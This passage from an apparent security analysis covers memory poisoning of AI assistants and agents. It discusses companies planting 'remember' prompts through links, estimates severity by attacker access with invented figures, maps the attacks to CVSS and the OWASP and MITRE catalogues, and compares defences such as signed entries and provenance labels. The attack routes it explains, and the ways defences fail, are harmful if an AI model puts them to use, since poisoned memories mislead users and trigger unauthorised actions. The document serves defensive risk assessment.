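The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft's report doesn't give the number of people who clicked, memories that assistants saved, or recommendations that changed. The count also comes from email traffic, so it could miss website buttons that nobody shared by email.

Microsoft illustrated the technique with a fictional website, showing an assistant that listed the site as a trusted source in its saved memories. This indicates that the method can work, but not how often. The researchers say effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, they could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had previously reported in Copilot.

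The report's examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief signs a contract worth millions because an AI assistant remembers a supplier's advertising. The researchers didn't identify a real customer who lost money this way.

Every case involved a real business, including one that sold security products, and Microsoft says that these were not hackers or scammers. The motive resembles that of search engine optimisation, in which website owners try to appear higher in search results. A business wants assistants to recommend it and has little reason to think that it is doing anything criminal. Users may still object to an assistant saving an advertisement as if it were their own preference.

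One case came closer to deception because the prompt promoted a web domain that people could easily confuse with a well-known site, and a fraudster could use the same method.

The companies needed very little skill, whereas attackers in research often use elaborate methods for tuning text. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including CiteMET, a software package that supplies ready-made code for the buttons. Its promoters describe such tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

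The prompts were also easy to recognise because all of them contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Microsoft recommends searching for these words to find more cases. If its researchers used a similar search, they would have missed prompts with subtler wording, so the sample may make real attempts look cruder than they are.

### How attempts become incidents

Later accounts can exaggerate such evidence. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, refers to "over 50 companies", although Microsoft reported 31. The mistake may come from Microsoft's summary, which mentions over 50 prompts. The entry also classifies the report as an incident with realised harm because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts.

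Another entry is titled *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (OECD, 2025), but it describes Rehberger's demonstration, so anyone counting the monitor's entries could mistake a researcher's test for a criminal attack. The monitor warns that its information doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

### Evidence of criminal use

In November, O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, an article in the technology publication IT Pro, that attackers were not yet using the technique broadly and that mainly researchers had demonstrated it. This is a general assessment, not a count of cases, and it does not rule out occasional criminal use.

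In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported on a threat model from the security company Forcepoint. The examples it cited for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot were demonstrations.

The IT Pro assessment fits Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals. If the word includes marketers, use of memory poisoning was already fairly widespread by February. The marketers' attempts show that people outside research will use link access, but not that anyone is using it to steal money or data.

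### What an absence of reports can show

A shortage of reported crimes could mean that few crimes have happened, or that victims and operators haven't recognised them. Suppose each successful attack has an independent chance d of leading to a public report. The chance of seeing no reports after N successful attacks is then

P(no reports) = (1 − d)ᴺ

If each successful attack has a 10% chance of being reported, a hundred of them would almost certainly produce at least one report. At 0.1%, all hundred would go unreported about 90% of the time. The true chance is unknown and probably differs a great deal between attacks.

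An attack becomes public only if someone notices the harm, traces it to a memory entry and discloses it. Tracing it can be difficult when the entry is weeks old. An office worker who emails a contract to the wrong address might blame a typing mistake, and a customer who receives a biased recommendation may not notice.

The delay can also defeat automatic checks. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some looked normal for much of the interaction. Those that changed the agent gradually or waited for a trigger could escape checks that examined one step at a time.

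Investigators need a record of what entered memory, when, and from which source. Microsoft advises developers to log each time a memory is created, read, changed or deleted, along with the memory's origin. In AWS's maturity levels for agent memory, central logs of memory events appear only at the second level. At the lowest level, operators can't distinguish contamination between sessions from normal behaviour.

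Products also differ in what they can record. Bedrock can store every prompt and response, which would help investigators reconstruct Unit 42's attack if the developer had turned logging on. Claude does not log members' memory edits, so an employer investigating an attack would have less evidence.

The lack of reports is more informative about some attacks than others. If criminals were regularly emptying ElizaOS wallets through poisoned memory, owners would probably notice the missing money, and the transfers would appear on a public blockchain. The owners might blame an ordinary prompt injection, though. A false belief that slightly changes an assistant's advice leaves no comparable evidence. Microsoft could count the companies' attempts only because the prompts were visible in the links, and it would have had no such evidence if they had been hidden in a document.

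## How the assumed attacker changes the severity estimate

Nobody has counted the real victims of memory poisoning, so estimates of its severity have to start from experiments. But an experiment's success rate covers only the steps that the researchers did not assume would succeed, and it leaves out how many people an attacker can reach.

### Six victims or six hundred

Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant that keeps a separate memory for each of them, and an attacker posts a web page containing a false claim. All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The page reaches the assistants of 1% of users. Of those assistants, 30% store the claim, 40% of the ones that stored it later retrieve it, and 50% of the ones that retrieved it act on it. The expected number of victims is

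10,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 6

Researchers testing this assistant could report several different success rates, depending on which steps they carry out themselves.

| What the researchers do themselves | What they leave to chance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Put the false entry in the assistant's prompt | Acting | 50% |
| Write the entry to the memory store | Retrieving and acting | 20% |
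| Make the assistant read the page | Storing, retrieving and acting | 6% |
| Nothing beyond posting the page | Every step | 0.06% |

Someone who applied the 20% from a store-access experiment to all 10,000 users would expect 2,000 victims instead of six.

Two thousand would be the right figure if all the users shared one memory and it already held the claim. With shared memory, an attacker with an ordinary account would need only one successful write. If an attempt has a 30% chance of working, the expected number of victims is 600, a hundred times the figure for separate memories, because the victims no longer have to come across the page themselves.

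The two attacks also carry different kinds of risk. The attack on the shared memory has a 70% chance of harming nobody and a 30% chance of harming about 2,000 people. With separate memories, if one user's outcome doesn't affect another's, the chance of harming nobody is only about one in 400, but the attacker is very unlikely to harm hundreds.

Even if users aren't independent of one another, the expected number of victims is six as long as each percentage describes the assistants that reached that step. That may not hold if the percentages come from different studies. Suppose the hundred exposed users are split evenly between two products. One stores the claim 50% of the time and retrieves it 60% of the time, while the other stores it 10% of the time and retrieves it 20% of the time. The average rates are still 30% and 40%, but the expected number of victims rises to eight. If the two retrieval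 rates are swapped, so that the product that stores more retrieves less, the number falls to four.

Whether readings are independent matters more when outside content can reach a shared memory. Suppose a hundred users have a shared assistant read the page, and each reading has a 30% chance of storing the claim. If the readings are independent, at least one will almost certainly store it, and the attacker can expect about 2,000 victims. But the readings involve the same text and the same software, so they might all succeed or all fail. The attacker would then have a 30% chance of about 2,000 victims, for an expected number of 600.

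Exposure can change the result more than any other factor. If the page reached only 0.1% of users with separate memories, the attacker could expect 0.6 victims. If he instead emailed all 10,000 and every assistant read its owner's mail, he could expect 600, as many as the insider with a shared memory. Changing the storage rate has a smaller effect. Replacing the invented 30% with GhostWriter's 98% gives about 20 victims, and using the 8.3% that Dash and colleagues measured for false facts on OpenClaw gives fewer than two.

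A severity estimate for an attack that requires write access to the memory store must include the chance that someone gets that access. If an intruder has a one in 1,000 chance each year of getting write access to the database that holds all 10,000 memories, the expected number of victims is two a year, so the attack with the higher success rate in experiments would pose the smaller risk.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, measured how much the attacker's access changes the success rate on a simulated company assistant that answers policy questions. When Sharma put false policies directly into the memory store, the assistant repeated them in 93% to 100% of tests. When the attacker could only talk to the assistant, which then wrote the entries itself, the rate was 65.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the store held 10 legitimate entries in the first case and 20 in the second. In the second case,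 the assistant retrieved the false entry in every test, so failed writes don't explain the lower rate. The assistant resisted the claim in three of the 15 scenarios, at least partly because some of the claims were implausible.

### Scoring the access levels

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security incident response teams, maintains it. Several of its measures concern how hard a flaw is to exploit, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) defines them as follows:

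- Privileges required: the rights the attacker must have before the attack.
- User interaction: whether another person has to take part, either passively, through ordinary use, or actively, through a specific conscious step.
- Attack complexity: whether the attacker has to get around built-in security measures.
- Attack requirements: whether success depends on other conditions in the target system.

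Earlier versions also had a measure called scope, for harm that spreads beyond the flawed system. Version 4.0 replaces it with separate ratings for the impact on the flawed system and on other systems.

The table gives one reasonable way to apply these measures to agent memory.

| Access | Privileges required | User interaction | Attack complexity | Attack requirements | Where harm can spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
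| Store | High for an administrator's rights, low for a limited account | Passive: an ordinary later request | Low, or high if the attacker must defeat signatures | Present: a matching request, sometimes a trigger | From the memory database to the agent and its tools |
| User, with shared memory | Low, or none if anyone can open an account | Passive | Low, or high if there is a filter to evade | Present: a matching request | From the agent to other people's tasks and tools |
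| Content | None | Passive, or active if the user must import a file in a specific way | Low, or high if there is a filter to evade | Present: the agent reads and stores the text, then gets a matching request | From the victim's agent to mail, files and other tools |
| Link | None | Active: the user clicks and may have to submit the prompt | Low, or high if there is a filter to evade | Present: the agent stores the text, then gets a matching request | The same as for content access |

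By these measures, content access is the most worrying level because the attacker needs no privileges and the attack may work without the victim doing anything unusual. Store access tends to produce high success rates in experiments, but it is less worrying if the attacker needs administrator rights.

The measures of difficulty fit agent memory less well. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the target system well, so the white-box knowledge that AgentPoison requires does not raise the difficulty rating unless it counts as a secret that research could not reveal. Attack complexity also does not depend on the number of attempts, so MINJA's 60 to 90 messages are rated the same as a single message.

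It's also unclear how to rate a model's own resistance. FIRST reserves high complexity for security measures that always stop an attacker who does nothing to get around them. If an attack sometimes works without extra effort, the obstacle looks more like an attack requirement, a condition that sometimes happens to favour the attacker. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 usually resisted simple attempts to plant false memories but hardly ever resisted optimised ones. Safety training is meant as a security measure, but it behaves more like an attack requirement because simple attempts sometimes succeed.

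Attack requirements can be rated only "none" or "present". An analyst would choose "present" whether the poisoned entry competes with three legitimate entries or 2,000, although attack success differed greatly in the populated-memory tests.

The user interaction rating is also ambiguous because the attack has two stages. An inbox assistant can store a malicious email without its owner doing anything, which suggests "none". But the harm may occur only when the owner makes a related request weeks later, so the table uses "passive" for the whole attack.

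The largest omission from CVSS scores is the number of victims. FIRST leaves organisations to consider the number of affected customers outside CVSS, so the attacks with 6 and 600 expected victims could get the same score. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes an optional measure, value density, of how much an attacker gains from a single attack. It could help distinguish shared from separate memories, but it never changes the score.

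FIRST also says analysts should assume any configuration the attack needs. For a memory service such as Mem0, this could mean scoring a cross-user attack as though every developer had chosen shared memory. The resulting score is a useful warning to developers but a poor guide to the risk for a shop that stores each customer's memories separately.

The shop can correct for this by adjusting the score to its own setup. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a network device whose score falls from 9.3 to 8.7 if a firewall protects it, and to 7.7 if the network also has a system that blocks known attacks. The score stays at 7.7 if the target is also available only some of the time. An organisation with a poisoned-memory problem would therefore do better to look at the individual ratings than at the total.

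The guide also explains how to account for whether anyone is using an attack. Without that information, CVSS scores a vulnerability as if the attacker has a working exploit, even though, according to FIRST, only 3% to 5% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits.

### Who the attacker is in OWASP and MITRE

Reports on memory poisoning often cite one of two catalogues. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" as ASI06. It is published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that produces lists of common software risks. In OWASP's article on MemoryTrap, the entry's co-lead describes the central problem as an agent carrying untrusted input forward. That description fits an attacker with content access well, but it could also cover a dishonest user.

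Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises ASI06 more broadly, as adversaries poisoning memory, context windows or the collections of documents that agents search. An earlier definition, in an OWASP draft of the entry, refers to exploiting an AI's short- and long-term memory to introduce false data. Neither specifies whether the attacker edits a database or sends an email.

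MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI systems in ATLAS. In entry AML.T0080, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, the attacker either prompts a model to save something to memory or prompts one that uses earlier messages as context. The entry doesn't list writing directly to the database as a method.

MITRE D3FEND's entry covers memory and conversation threads separately. *Memory* describes memory as a database specific to one user, which an attacker can poison through prompt injection, either directly with their own prompts or indirectly through content that the model reads. This description fits personal assistants better than it fits the shared memory that MINJA requires. *Thread* covers poisoned conversations, which can affect several people if they share the thread. It also mentions an attacker who has stolen a user's API keys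 and can add queries directly.

According to Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned*, Microsoft's report on companies planting favourable memories also uses the Memory label, although those companies used links to plant them. A label from either catalogue therefore helps in finding related attacks, but someone estimating severity still has to work out what access each attack needs.

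### The case for assuming a strong attacker

A defence that works only while attackers don't know about it may stop working soon after its release. Security researchers therefore often test defences against someone who knows how they work and tries to get around them. SENTINEL's main filter, for example, failed when Karamchandani and colleagues tested it this way.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a detector that uses a language model to identify memories that look malicious. The detector reduced the success rate of blatant attacks from 43.8% to 6.5%, but it reduced the rate only from 22.2% to 12.9% when the attacker forged evidence that the planted claim was trustworthy. However, this attacker was preparing for a different defence, which Louck had designed. A third defence, which traces where memories came from and checks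 them against trusted records, let through 24.4% of the blatant attacks and none of the forged ones. An attacker who is well informed about one defence may therefore do worse against another.

Researchers also have a reason to study attackers with access to the memory store because some insiders have permission to write to it. Sharma adds that an outsider could gain that access through a badly configured database or a flaw that lets them insert their own database commands.

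An attack can also cost much less than researchers expect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) studied collections of web images that developers use to train AI models. These collections list web addresses, some on expired domains that anyone can buy. The paper estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large collections for $60.

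That result is a good reason not to dismiss an attack just because nobody has found an easy way to carry it out. But it doesn't justify assuming that an easy way exists, because Carlini and colleagues made their case by identifying a route and calculating what it would cost. A comparable study of access to memory stores would show how an outsider could write to a real agent's memory and how much that would cost.

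### The case for studying the attackers people have seen

Apruzzese and colleagues argue in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022) that people who attack machine learning systems mostly use simple tactics. Gradients are the calculations that many researchers use to tune an attack against a model whose internals they know. The paper recommends threat models that account for what an attack costs, since attackers usually prefer a cheap method that works well enough.

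The companies that Microsoft found fit this description, since they used ready-made buttons and plain requests to be remembered. An organisation that prepared only for optimised triggers could miss this kind of link.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to test the assumptions in AI security research. It found that all the established threat models it examined applied to some real systems, but that researchers often gave the attacker information that would rarely be available in practice. The survey therefore supports criticizing how much these studies assume attackers know, but not ignoring the attacks altogether. It also covered AI systems in general, so it can't be used to estimate how often attackers could learn the contents of an agent's memory.

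Relying on observed attackers has a weakness when the technology is new, because the attacks that are hardest to notice will be missing from the record. Attackers can also change their methods once a defence blocks the simple ones.

The better standard depends on the decision. A company deciding which problem to fix this month should give more weight to attacks people are already using and to the access its own product allows. A developer claiming that a defence is secure should test it against someone who knows how it works. Developers should apply the same test to design choices that would be hard to reverse, and to agents that can do irreversible harm, such as deleting patient records.

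The two standards also require different evidence. An attack is more worrying if it succeeds with little access and little knowledge, and a defence is more convincing if it holds against an attacker who has a lot of both. A defence that fails against an intruder with full control of the database may still be useful against an attacker who can only send emails. The success rate of an attack that needs such control is a poor reason to rank it as more severe than one that needs only an email.

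### The choice of attacker also selects the defence

How well Sharma's first defence works depends on how the attacker writes to memory. When the agent saves a memory, a server signs it by using a secret key to compute a code from the text, the session and the time. The agent later ignores any entry without a valid code. This cut the success rate of direct database writes from 93–100% to 0%, but attacks through the agent's normal write path still succeeded 93–100% of the time because the server had signed those entries too.

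In MINJA, the agent writes the false record itself, but Sharma calls the direct database writes "MINJA-style", which could lead readers to think that signatures stop MINJA. In the later test, where the attacker only talks to the assistant, Sharma notes that signatures can't filter out the resulting entries.

Saidi (2026) states the general limit of signatures in *MutMem*: "A false claim can be correctly signed". Saidi's threat model includes an honest signer who is mistaken. The office assistant is in this position when it accepts a false email about a colleague's new address and signs the resulting memory.

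Signatures don't stop every attacker with store access either. The plugin that Karamchandani and colleagues describe has permission to write memories, so a server might sign the plugin's entries automatically. A malicious script on a user's own computer might be able to read the signing key if the agent stores it there.

Sharma's second defence is for attackers whose entries carry valid signatures. The agent retrieves 20 entries and answers the question five times, each time using five entries chosen at random. Another model judges the answers, and the agent gives one that matches the majority verdict. If one of the 20 entries is false, it has a 25% chance of appearing in each sample. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five samples is

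10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

The defence limits how often an attack with one false entry can succeed, even if the model always follows that entry when it sees it. In tests, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. But the limit rises to 40.2% with two false entries and 68.4% with three, so it offers little reassurance against a campaign like MINJA's. The defence also requires ten model calls per question instead of one.

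The number of entries the attacker can write may also explain why tests of the defence A-MemGuard gave such different results. Sharma's version reduced the attack's success rate to 3.8% when the attacker had written one entry, but A-MemGuard didn't protect the medical agent from the 23 entries that Karamchandani and colleagues forged. Sharma's version compares an answer that uses memory with one that doesn't, so the two tests differed in more than the number of entries.

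Louck's defence is designed for attackers with content access. The software labels each memory by its origin, and the label stays with the information when the agent summarises it or passes it through a tool. An untrusted memory can't cause a payment or other consequential action unless two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that specific action. In tests on eight models, no attack succeeded against this defence, while 68% of attacks that disguised the text's origin got past a defence that judged the content.

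This result depends on the software labelling each source correctly. If an attacker's prompt arrives through a link, software that assigns trust by channel would probably label it as the user's. The result also doesn't cover biased answers, so a false memory could still make an assistant recommend a bad supplier.

The table compares four defences. "Actions" means steps such as payments and sending data, and doesn't include advice.

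| Defence | Store access | User access with shared memory | Content access | Link access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed entries | Stops writes made without the key | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Separate memory for each user | Doesn't stop someone who can write to every memory | Stops one user from poisoning another's memory | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Saving only the user's own messages | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Stopped most attacks in tests by Piet and colleagues | Doesn't stop it |
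| Limiting actions by a memory's origin | Works only if the attacker can't change the labels | Limits actions if other users count as untrusted | Limits actions, not biased advice | Doesn't stop it if the prompt counts as the user's own |

In the worked example, giving each user a separate memory would protect the insider's 600 expected victims. Neither separate memories nor signed entries would protect the six people harmed through the web page. A filter that halved the share of assistants storing the claim would reduce the six to three.

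An agent that works in a Slack channel and also reads outside documents needs protection against both colleagues and strangers. Giving each user a separate memory would remove much of the reason for sharing an assistant. The organisation could instead let the agent remember what it reads but require a person to approve any payment or data transfer that relies on those memories. That would still leave colleagues exposed to bad advice, and it would work only if the approver checked the details somewhere other than the agent's memory.
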